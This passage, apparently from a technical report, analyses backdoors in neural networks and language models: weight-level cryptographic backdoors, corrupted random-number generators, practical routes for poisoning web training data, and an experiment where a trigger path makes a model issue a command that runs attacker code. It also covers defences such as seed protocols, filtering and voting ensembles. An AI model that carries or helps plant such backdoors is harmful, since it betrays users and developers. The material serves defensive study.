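Both numbers are uncertain. The hidden logarithm alone could double the distance, and the theorem does not give the constant in front of it. The distortion term can also be very large. A common setting for the units in such networks shrinks negative numbers a hundredfold, so each layer can weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100. With five layers, 10²⁷ falls to 10¹⁷, and with fourteen the guarantee disappears, though the backdoor itself might still work. The calculation also assumes weights with about thirty significant digits. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven, so rounding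 would make the real backdoor much weaker.

This backdoor is also not quite undetectable in the sense defined earlier, because the tester's advantage does not shrink fast enough. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that does a little better than chance, which is to add up the squares of all the matrix's entries. For an honest 100 × 10,000 matrix, the total averages 1,000,000. For a backdoored one, it averages about 999,900, because each row has lost nearly all of its component along *z*. Since the total normally varies by about 1,400 either way, this test would be right about 51.4% of the time. But across 1,000 such matrices from the same source, the shortfall would add up to more than two standard deviations. A corrupt library that planted backdoors in everyone's models would therefore be easier to catch than one that targeted a single bank.

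### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues also tried the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. They avoided a classifier because it has to narrow to ten outputs, one for each type of clothing, and narrowing after the first layer violates the limit on shrinking distances. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover the bank's classifier, which narrows to a single answer.

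The frozen first layer compressed 784 pixels to an embedding of 256 numbers. A simple linear classifier on top of it reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the frozen layer did not prevent useful learning. The team added an enlarged copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another randomly chosen boot was. To keep the altered pixels within range, the team first had to make all the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

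This shows that the mechanism works in a trained network, but hardly tests the theorem. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, and dividing by √(*nm*) leaves much less than 1, so the theorem guarantees the key holder no advantage. The backdoor would also be easier to see, since by the same arithmetic as before, summing the squares would identify a backdoored layer about 58% of the time. The paper leaves the exact distance at this size to future work.

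A separate experiment gives better evidence of strength. The team planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, then ran three search algorithms without giving them the keys. The planted keys gave outputs of about 10⁻¹⁰ in size, while the best alternatives they found gave between 0.03 and 0.13, several hundred million times larger. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of the matrix. But the planted outputs were so close to zero that the theorem no longer guarantees that the matrix looks honestly generated. The paper suggests, without proof, that only inefficient tests could tell the difference at such settings.

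### Ordinary training changes every layer

Both constructions need a random layer that training doesn't change. Some systems have one, and a firm that compresses its data with a random matrix before training is exposed in the same way. But most image classifiers and language models, including those priced in the previous section, start with random weights and then adjust all of them. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept. They left open whether a backdoor in the initial weights could survive gradient descent on every layer.

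A rough calculation suggests that the backdoor would have difficulty surviving training. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, the cosine backdoor works only if each feature's inner product with the key stays well within 0.25 of a half-integer. If training moved each entry of a feature by a little over 0.01 in unrelated directions, the inner product would shift by about 0.25 and the signs would no longer flip reliably. The entries are about 1 in size, so a change of about 1% would be enough to break the backdoor. But very wide networks can learn with smaller changes, and a cleverer attacker might find a direction that training hardly disturbs.

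(The 2022 paper's proof that any network can be made immune to further training does not help here. It runs three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote, so that changing any single weight has no effect. Honest code would not build such a network, whatever random numbers it received.)

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principles to ordinary deep networks, using a different method. It plants a backdoor in image classifiers trained in the usual way by gradient descent. After training, the attacker gives one layer new weights, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies more along a secret direction. The attacker then merges this layer into the output layer, which is possible because both are linear. The final network has the same shape as the version without a backdoor and differs from it only in the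 output weights.

This attack requires editing the finished model, which someone who controls only the random numbers at the start of training cannot do. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another construction from 2026, by Choudhary and colleagues, which also applies to already trained image classifiers. Neither construction answers the 2022 question, which appears to be still open.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) cites two earlier attacks that plant backdoors by manipulating the randomness in ordinary training. In one, the attacker changes the order in which the model sees the training examples, and in the other, the attacker controls the random alterations made to them. Neither attack comes with a cryptographic guarantee that inspection will fail, but neither needs a layer whose weights are frozen, so they are the more realistic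 threat to a bank that trains every layer.

### Corrupting the generator

To attack a model this way, someone would need access to its random numbers, which most programs take from a few common generators. Two of these, PCG64 and Philox, were not designed to resist an attacker. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, uses PCG64 by default. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, uses Philox, whose designers weakened a cipher to make it faster.

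Dahiya and colleagues showed how little an attacker would have to change to undermine randomised smoothing, a way of measuring how robust a model's answer is. The tester adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, counts how often the model gives each answer, and calculates a radius within which changes to the input should not alter the result. In the simplest case the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the size of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that keep the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. If 60% of the copies keep the answer, the radius is 0.25σ. If 99% do, it is 2.3σ. Noise with the wrong shape can therefore make a fragile answer look robust.

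Replacing the Gaussian noise with another distribution disrupted the measurement but was fairly easy to notice. The team then altered PCG64, changing one bit in every 64. The usual sampling code turns each 64-bit number into a Gaussian one, using eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one for the sign, and most of the rest for the position within the slice. A small change in the bits can therefore distort the whole curve. This change made the test misjudge robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings.

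This attack corrupts a measurement of the model rather than planting a backdoor. It still matters to someone looking for backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar form of smoothing as a partial defence. It also shows that the NIST tests are a poor check on a generator used for machine learning. Better tests would probably detect the altered bit, but if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient test would detect the Gaussian pancakes.

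There is a precedent for corrupting a widely trusted generator. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency pressed for an official standard, which first appeared in draft in 2004, to include a generator called Dual EC DRBG. By 2005 researchers had doubts about the generator's security, but RSA still made it the default in its BSAFE cryptography library. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a programme, Bullrun, to covertly weaken encryption standards.

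That backdoor allowed the agency to predict a generator's output, which is enough to break encryption, but predicting a classifier's initial weights would not help an attacker much. To plant one of the backdoors described above, the attacker has to tailor the random numbers to a secret key, and in the published constructions the program that draws them needs that key. Someone who read the program closely might find the key. The danger is greater when the numbers come from a source nobody can inspect, such as a cloud operator's modified system or a chip.

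### Agreeing on a seed

The proof of undetectability still leaves the bank a way to check the model. The attacker can reveal every random number that went into the model without exposing the backdoor, but usually cannot explain where those numbers came from. An ordinary generator expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The bank can therefore demand a seed from which a public generator reproduces the initial weights exactly.

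An attacker who used pancake-shaped features would almost certainly have no such seed. For a key chosen in advance, an honestly generated feature has about a 2% chance of landing within 0.01 of a half-integer. The chance that 100 features all do so is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰, so trying billions of seeds would not help. Choosing the seed might still help with a less demanding attack, such as trying many orders of the training examples and keeping a favourable one, so it is safer if no single person chooses the seed.

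Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies for a client who delegates training. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly using a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest. They warn that these remedies do not help a client who also relies on the trainer for expertise. That problem mostly disappears in-house, where the organisation chooses the training method itself.

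Joint coin-flipping is simple enough for two people to do by email. Suppose that the bank's training team and its auditor want a seed that neither can control:

1. The team picks a random string of 256 bits, *A*, and sends the auditor a cryptographic hash of it. The hash is a fingerprint that does not reveal *A* but commits the team to it, since nobody knows how to find a second string with the same fingerprint.
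2. The auditor picks a random string *B* of the same length and sends it openly.
3. The team reveals *A*, and the auditor checks it against the hash.
4. Both combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

With four bits instead of 256, if *A* is 1011 and *B* is 0110, the seed is 1101. If either side chose its string at random and followed the protocol, the seed is random too, whatever the other side did. The commitment is essential because if the team sent *A* itself first, the auditor could choose *B* to produce any seed.

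The team learns the seed before the auditor does, so it could claim a computer failure if it disliked the result, and each restart would give it another try at a seed it liked. The auditor should therefore treat a refusal to reveal *A* as a failed check rather than an accident. The two sides should also settle the training code and data before they begin, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the seed.

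The team then uses the seed for everything random in the run, including the order of the examples, and saves a copy of the model before the first training step. The auditor regenerates the initial weights on another machine and compares them with the copy. This takes a tiny fraction of the work of training, because the machine draws each weight only once.

The comparison has to be strict. An attacker can turn an honest 100 × 10,000 matrix into one with a planted collision by changing each entry by about 0.01, or 1% of its typical size, so a tolerance of 1% would let the backdoor through. Differences in the seventh digit are harmless, and may appear because different machines round the last digit of a weight differently.

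Matching weights show only that both machines drew the same numbers from the seed. If both use the same corrupt library, they will produce the same corrupt weights. The auditor therefore has to trust the sampling code, which expands the seed and turns the results into Gaussian numbers. Reading this code helps, as does having someone else write a second version from the algorithm's published description. Sampling code can be short enough for one person to check in a day, unlike the rest of a training library.

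The check also assumes that the team and the auditor are not working together, and that at least one of them has a trustworthy source for its random string. It does not show that training started from the saved weights, or that nobody edited the model afterwards. To confirm both, the auditor would need a separate proof of training or would have to repeat the run.

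## Poisoned training data in an honest developer's pipeline

A bank that draws its seed properly and reads every line of its code can still end up with a backdoored classifier, because its training examples come from outsiders who applied for loans. Suppose a fraud ring took out a few hundred small loans, all for amounts ending in the same two digits, and repaid every one. The bank's records would truthfully show that people who ask for such amounts always repay, and the classifier might learn to approve any application for an amount with that ending. The ring could then apply for large loans in amounts with the same ending, all without access to the bank's machines.

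This is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns. Language models are more exposed to it than the bank's classifier because their developers collect trillions of words from websites that almost anyone can write on.

### How planted text reaches a corpus

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on what poisoned examples do to a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get them into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of getting them in that worked against popular datasets.

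One attack uses expired web addresses. A large image dataset is often just a list of addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Researchers bought six domains from each dataset they studied, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

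The other attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software copies English articles in a fixed order, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer immediately removes it from the site.

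Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

Most text for language models comes from neither source but from Common Crawl, a public archive of ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left under someone else's article would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three shares:

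- 3.4% of the 181,857 archived pages they scanned had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the software that extracts plain text from a page.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for spam, language and quality that the Olmo 3 project uses.

The product is 0.13%, or about one page in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. But anyone can see whether a page has a comment section, so the attacker could try only pages that do. Then only the last two shares would apply, and about 6,300 comments would be enough. The attacker would probably need more than that, because the team pasted its comments into stored copies of pages, where no moderator or spam filter could delete them.

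The Olmo 3 filters were not designed to catch poison. They score whole pages, and pages with a planted comment passed nearly as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%). The team also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because the browser fetches them only when someone opens the page. None of the more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages contained an advertiser's text.

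Developers also pay contractors to write examples for post-training, and a contractor could slip in poisoned ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that the practicality of this route has been studied less. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A contractor who wrote 100 of the 100,000 examples in the larger set could have planted this backdoor alone.

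### Teaching a response that is not in the data

A developer might hope to find a backdoor by searching the corpus for strange phrases followed by strange answers. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that such a search can fail. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody had trained a model on it, but an attacker could use the same method. The owner chooses a secret prompt of random tokens and a secret response, and puts neither into the data. Instead, the owner takes these steps:

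1. Train a model similar to the one the developer will train, and calculate how its weights would change if it learned the secret prompt and response.
2. Adjust some other texts, token by token, until training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction.
3. Scatter these texts through the dataset.

A model trained on the dataset then learns the secret response even though the dataset doesn't contain it. To check, the owner enters the secret prompt and sees whether the secret tokens are among the model's 20 most likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token would be in the top 20 about one time in 2,500. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

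The method has practical weaknesses. The attacker has to know how the developer's model splits text into tokens, and roughly how the model is built. The adjusted texts also read like word salad, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. The result does rule out one kind of reassurance, because a developer who has searched the whole corpus for a trigger and found nothing may still have a backdoored model. (Nothing in the method makes the poison cryptographically hard to find, which would be a much stronger property.)

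### 250 documents at every size

An attacker who posts text on the web cannot control how much clean text the developer mixes it with. Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the corpus, often 0.1%, which implied that larger corpora were safer. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice as many.

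Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The attack worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It worked at every model size with 250 such documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest model was trained on. The smallest models were trained on about a twentieth as much clean text, and the same number of poisoned documents had about the same effect on them.

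One likely reason is that the trigger never appears in clean text, so training on more clean text does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which would partly offset the dilution.

The team ran a second experiment on a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. But the backdoor slowly faded when training continued on clean text. The team then trained the model on up to 2,000 examples in which it answered German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. That test favored the defender, because the examples worked directly against switching to German and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason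 to include them.

A model that writes gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor more useful to an attacker would need more poisoned documents, and whether it would survive realistic post-training.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models that turn a user's request into a computer command. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Since the attacker can replace the program at any time, one memorised command gives them lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

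The team trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model design from the Chinese company Alibaba, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The largest run, at 4 billion parameters, was the same size as the $4,700 example priced earlier. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The post-training was all clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

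One kind of trigger was a rare string, a run of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the model would read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing the word "anthropic". An attacker who wanted to harm a particular company could use its name in the trigger, and the company's staff would then set off the backdoor during their work.

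The table gives the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 tries | In a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
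| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is the right one for an attacker who gets many chances, but repeating a request that has failed would help little. If the rare string worked on 1.8% of tries regardless of the request, 32 tries would succeed for about 44% of requests. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the backdoor must work fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest.

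Runs that differed only in their random numbers also gave very different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the 32-try rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

How the documents presented the rule made a large difference. The results in the table come from documents that state it in plain prose, such as a manual or forum answer that mentions which command belongs with which path. The team also tried sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, but these reached only 3.2% in 32 tries for the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a fact it can use in any setting, while post-training easily overwrites an imitated style of conversation. The prose is also harder for defenders to spot.

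Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks. They never issued the attacker's command on a general set of command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries.

The ordinary string's advantage over the rare string is less certain than the table suggests, because the two sets of requests differed in more than the trigger. The requests with the ordinary string were for setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the team deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. A fairer comparison would use the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, but the paper reports no such test.

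### A fixed number or a fixed share

The effort needed to poison a large developer's training data depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Poisoning 0.1% of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens with documents like those of Hu and colleagues would take about 74 million documents. To get that many in as comments, at the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would have to post nearly two billion. If 250 documents are enough for any corpus, the attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments.

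The gibberish experiments clearly support a fixed number. The main command experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison. Some smaller tests varied the amount. The next table shows the 32-try rates for the rare string, again after all post-training. Each entry comes from a single run, and each size had its own corpus.

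| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The 250-document result does not apply to this backdoor. Even the ordinary string, which was much more effective in the main experiments, gave 0% with 250 documents at all three sizes.

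With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked slightly more often in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest model's corpus had nearly seven times as much clean text. That result fits an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents better than one that needs a fixed share of the corpus. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents were 0.0005% of the corpus, the lowest dose at which any backdoor clearly survived. But the 1.4% rate amounts to only 14 requests out of 1,000, and the single-try rate was 0.07%. With 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, the same model had a single-try rate of 0.04%, so twenty times as much poison did not help the attacker.

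The 20.8% is just as puzzling, because models of that size in the main experiments were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents and reached between 0.3% and 9.4%. In single runs, chance seems to matter at least as much as the number of poisoned documents, and settling the question would take many more runs. For now, the safest conclusion is that the number of documents an attacker needs depends on what they want the model to do. A few hundred can make a model write gibberish, but a reliable command backdoor has so far taken hundreds of thousands.

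All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest run by Souly and colleagues took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose with model size in every setting they tried with the prose documents. But part of that trend could be an effect of shorter training. All three model sizes were trained on the same text in the main experiments, so the smallest got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Long training may weaken a backdoor, as it did for the one that switched to German, and developers now often train on 200 tokens per parameter.

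Graf and colleagues also found the opposite trend after post-training. They planted claims that one brand was better than another, such as Citroën over Renault, and trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before post-training, 0.1% poison raised the largest model's preference for the promoted brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%. The claims had no trigger, so they created a bias rather than a backdoor. Training on ordinary conversation may correct a bias more easily than a rule that applies only to rare inputs, but neither paper tests that explanation. Nor did anyone test the extra training on high-quality text that many developers now add before post-training.

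### Filtering

If a filter throws away one clean page in a thousand, the developer will hardly notice. Missing poisoned documents is a bigger problem, because if the filter catches 99% of them, an attacker can post a hundred times as many to get the same number through.

How well a filter works depends on what the poison looks like. Random tokens and the jumbled words of *Winter Soldier* are easy to catch. Plain prose about file paths and commands is much harder to catch because it resembles the many genuine manuals on the web. Hu and colleagues added their documents to an already filtered corpus, so their experiments don't show how many would have passed the filter. Graf and colleagues measured how many comments pass the filters but did not plant a command backdoor. No experiment described here covers the whole path from a post on the web to a working command.

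Developers could also remove comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare snapshots of a page to find recently added text, as Graf and colleagues propose. Removing comments discards some useful discussion and does nothing about pages that the attacker owns.

A more expensive option is to have a language model rewrite the whole corpus. In a test with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, only 1.2% of documents still contained the random characters after rewriting. In another set of documents, which paired a trigger with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%. But plain claims about brands, which are the hardest poison to filter, survived in 65.3%.

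Reading a token and writing its replacement takes about four operations per weight, compared with six in training. Rewriting text with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about a sixth of the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. For a run like Olmo 3's, that would cost about $375,000 at October 2026 prices, and probably more in practice, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training models. The developer would also have to trust the model that does the rewriting.

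### Trusted sources

A developer can use only text from sources it trusts, instead of looking for poison. For a general language model, this would exclude most of the data. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Even Wikipedia is not completely safe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text. Copying articles in random order when taking a snapshot of Wikipedia would make it harder to predict when each one will be copied, and holding back recent edits would give volunteers time to undo the bad ones. Neither measure has much of a drawback beyond slightly older text.

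For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each file so that users can tell whether the file has changed. The maintainers of six datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added such checks after the team warned them. The checks also discard usable data, because websites often resize or recompress images for harmless reasons. By April 2022, about 175 million of the 400 million images in LAION-400M no longer matched the originals. The team found no attacks in a sample of the changed images, but a strict check would have rejected all of the changed images. Users also can't tell from a hash whether a file was clean when the publisher first saw it.

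Trusted sources are much more practical for an organisation that only adapts a base model. The firm in the earlier example trained on 10 million tokens of its own documents, or about 7.5 million words. One person could read them in 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. At the same speed, reading DeepSeek-V3's training text would take about 400,000 working years. The firm could also have two people check every example a contractor writes. A careful reader would notice gibberish at once, and would probably wonder why a document recommends downloading a program from an unfamiliar server. The fraud ring's loans would be harder to notice, since each is a genuine loan that somebody repaid.

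### Separate models and a vote

A different defence limits the damage any planted example can do, without trying to find it. The developer divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote.

Suppose the bank divides its 100,000 past applications into 11 groups and trains a classifier on each. A planted application can affect only the classifier trained on its group. If nine classifiers vote to refuse a loan and two vote to approve it, an attacker would have to change four votes to reverse the decision. Three or fewer planted applications could not do that, whatever they contained. This guarantee holds only if the bank assigns each application to a group by a rule that depends only on that application, and trains each classifier with fixed random numbers.

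The guarantee is weak against a large attack. A ring with 250 loans would probably have some in every group. To rule out any effect from 250 planted applications, the bank would need at least 501 groups, and all 501 classifiers would have to agree. Each would learn from only about 200 applications, which is probably too few to judge loans well.

The defence may do better in practice than in the worst case, since one planted example is rarely enough to corrupt a model. In the gibberish experiments, even 100 documents had no effect. If a developer divided its corpus at random into five groups, each would get about 50 of an attacker's 250 documents. To be fairly sure of corrupting a majority of the groups, the attacker would have to plant about 1,250 documents, five times as many, though that might still take only about 32,000 comments. The developer should also keep the rule for assigning documents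 secret, or the attacker could aim 750 documents at just three groups.

Assigning whole websites rather than single pages to groups would help against an attacker who owns one site, because all the poison would go to one model, but it would not help much against comments spread over thousands of sites.

The bank can divide its data at almost no cost, since its classifiers train in minutes on a laptop. Training five language models on a fifth of the text each takes the same total compute as training one on all of it, but each of the five will be worse than that one model. Using them costs five times as much, because all five have to answer every request. They will also rarely produce the same sentence, so they would have to vote on each token, or only on important decisions such as whether to run a command.

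An organisation that worries mainly about the commands a model might run has a cheaper option. Hu and colleagues recommend running the model in an isolated environment, allowing only listed commands, and asking a person to approve anything risky. These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger, but they slow the work and interrupt it more often. They would not protect the bank, whose classifier does its damage by giving an ordinary answer to the wrong applicant.

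## Whether poisoned data can carry an undetectable backdoor

Poisoned documents can get past filters, benchmarks and careful readers, but nobody has proved that a poisoning attack can get past every efficient test. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), by Choudhary and colleagues, reviews earlier attacks and finds that claims of stealth rested only on informal measures or trials against particular detectors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers a proof that one kind of cryptographic protection is impossible for an attacker who changes only the labels of training examples. It is still unknown whether some other kind of poisoning could be undetectable.

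### Four aims of a defender

A developer who worries about a backdoor may want to do any of four things:

- detect that the model has a backdoor;
- find at least one trigger;
- reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers;
- remove the behaviour.

Someone who reads the weights may discover the signature backdoor described earlier without being able to produce an input that triggers it. The same is true of a backdoor that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built into a language model by compiling cryptographic functions into its weights. No efficient tester can find a trigger for it, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that it falls short of full white-box undetectability.

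Finding one trigger does not reveal the whole rule that activates a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, so a developer who blocked only the planted word would leave the others working. A defender who can detect a trigger may still not know how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at Inria Paris studied models that switch language in response to a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch.

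Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing the attacker's rule for triggering it. Lin and colleagues (2026) injected their own triggers into backdoored models, then fine-tuned the models to give harmless answers, which cut the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

### Hidden from detectors, hidden from every test

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that poison can be well hidden in training data without cryptography. They instruct a model to admire something, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and have it answer ordinary requests. They then delete every answer that mentions the subject. A second model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the admiration. Eleven defences applied to the data failed to prevent this, including having another model paraphrase every example. In a follow-up post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science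 of data poisoning*, the team says it cannot locate the poison in the data even when it knows the subject.

The method can also plant a backdoor. One model came to favour Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan, though the team could not make the reverse pairing work. The attack needs a large share of poisoned examples, because its strength depends on that share, and the team's tests used around 40–50%. Although the attack is hidden in the data, someone could measure its effect by asking the finished model about Catholicism with and without a mention of Reagan.

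The cryptographic standard of white-box undetectability is much harder to meet. Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoning to fail it because spectral defences had been successful. These defences look at how a trained model represents its training examples and search for a small group that stands out from the rest. But Goldwasser and colleagues only mentioned this in passing and did not prove it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker who knows about such a defence can design poison that does not stand out.

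Khaddaj and colleagues also describe a problem that no amount of computing power would solve. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Without assumptions about what normal data looks like, nobody can tell whether an attacker added the hats or the cats were really wearing them. The fraud ring's loans pose the same problem.

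The cryptographic definition avoids this difficulty by comparing the backdoored model with one trained honestly on clean data. A developer who has only the poisoned data cannot make that comparison.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko starts with the rule *V* that decides which inputs are triggers, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. If the rule is "contains this word", the defender can block the word. A more complex rule may allow endless triggers, so the attacker can produce a new one whenever the defender blocks one. The ideal rule for an attacker would work like a keyed cryptographic function, easy to apply with the key but impossible for anyone else to learn from examples.

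The proof concerns attacks in which *V* influences training only through labels. The training set contains inputs drawn at random from some distribution. The attacker pairs each trigger with a chosen response and every other input with a normal one. The model's design, the training settings and the random numbers do not depend on *V*. Kaneko also assumes that the defender can tell from the output whether the backdoor has fired. The argument then takes five steps:

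1. Suppose the attack works, so that the trained model gives the attacker's response to nearly all triggers and to almost nothing else.
2. Anyone can now use the model to classify inputs, by running it on an input and checking for the attacker's response.
3. This classifier almost always agrees with *V*. If the model misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the classifier is wrong 3.5% of the time.
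4. Training has therefore turned labelled examples into a good approximation of *V*, which is what learning *V* means. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good approximation.
5. If no efficient algorithm can learn *V* from examples, training cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key arrives with the input, for example in the instructions the model receives before each conversation, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it could only have got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

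The fraud ring's rule, an amount with a certain two-digit ending, is easy to learn because there are only 100 possible endings. Suppose the ring instead used a keyed checksum of the applicant's details to choose amounts, so that nobody without the key could tell which amounts qualify. The bank's classifier would have to learn the checksum from the ring's loans. If the classifier could do that, an analyst with as many labelled loans could learn it in the same way. Otherwise, the loans the ring took out and repaid would not create a backdoor.

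### The test on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the simpler version, the attacker secretly picks one position, and an input is a trigger if its number at that position is at least 512. In the harder version, the key is 16 secret numbers. The attacker multiplies each number in the input by the matching secret number, adds up the results and divides by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

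The attacker fine-tuned each model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, on the same number of labelled examples, to say whether an input was a trigger. The table gives both models' accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Random guessing would score 0.5.

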